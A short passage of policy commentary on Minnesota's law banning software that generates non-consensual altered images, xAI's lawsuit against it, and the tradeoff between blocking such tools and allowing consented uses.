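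Minnesota's law instead targets the software. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reported xAI's challenge to the law in July, two months before a federal judge declined to block it. Unlike the laws on publication, a ban on tools can prevent a picture from being made. It can also block lawful uses, such as a model altering pictures of herself. A legislature could reduce that problem by allowing the tools when the person shown has consented, but the software would then need a reliable way to check consent, which CreatorCore allegedly never had.
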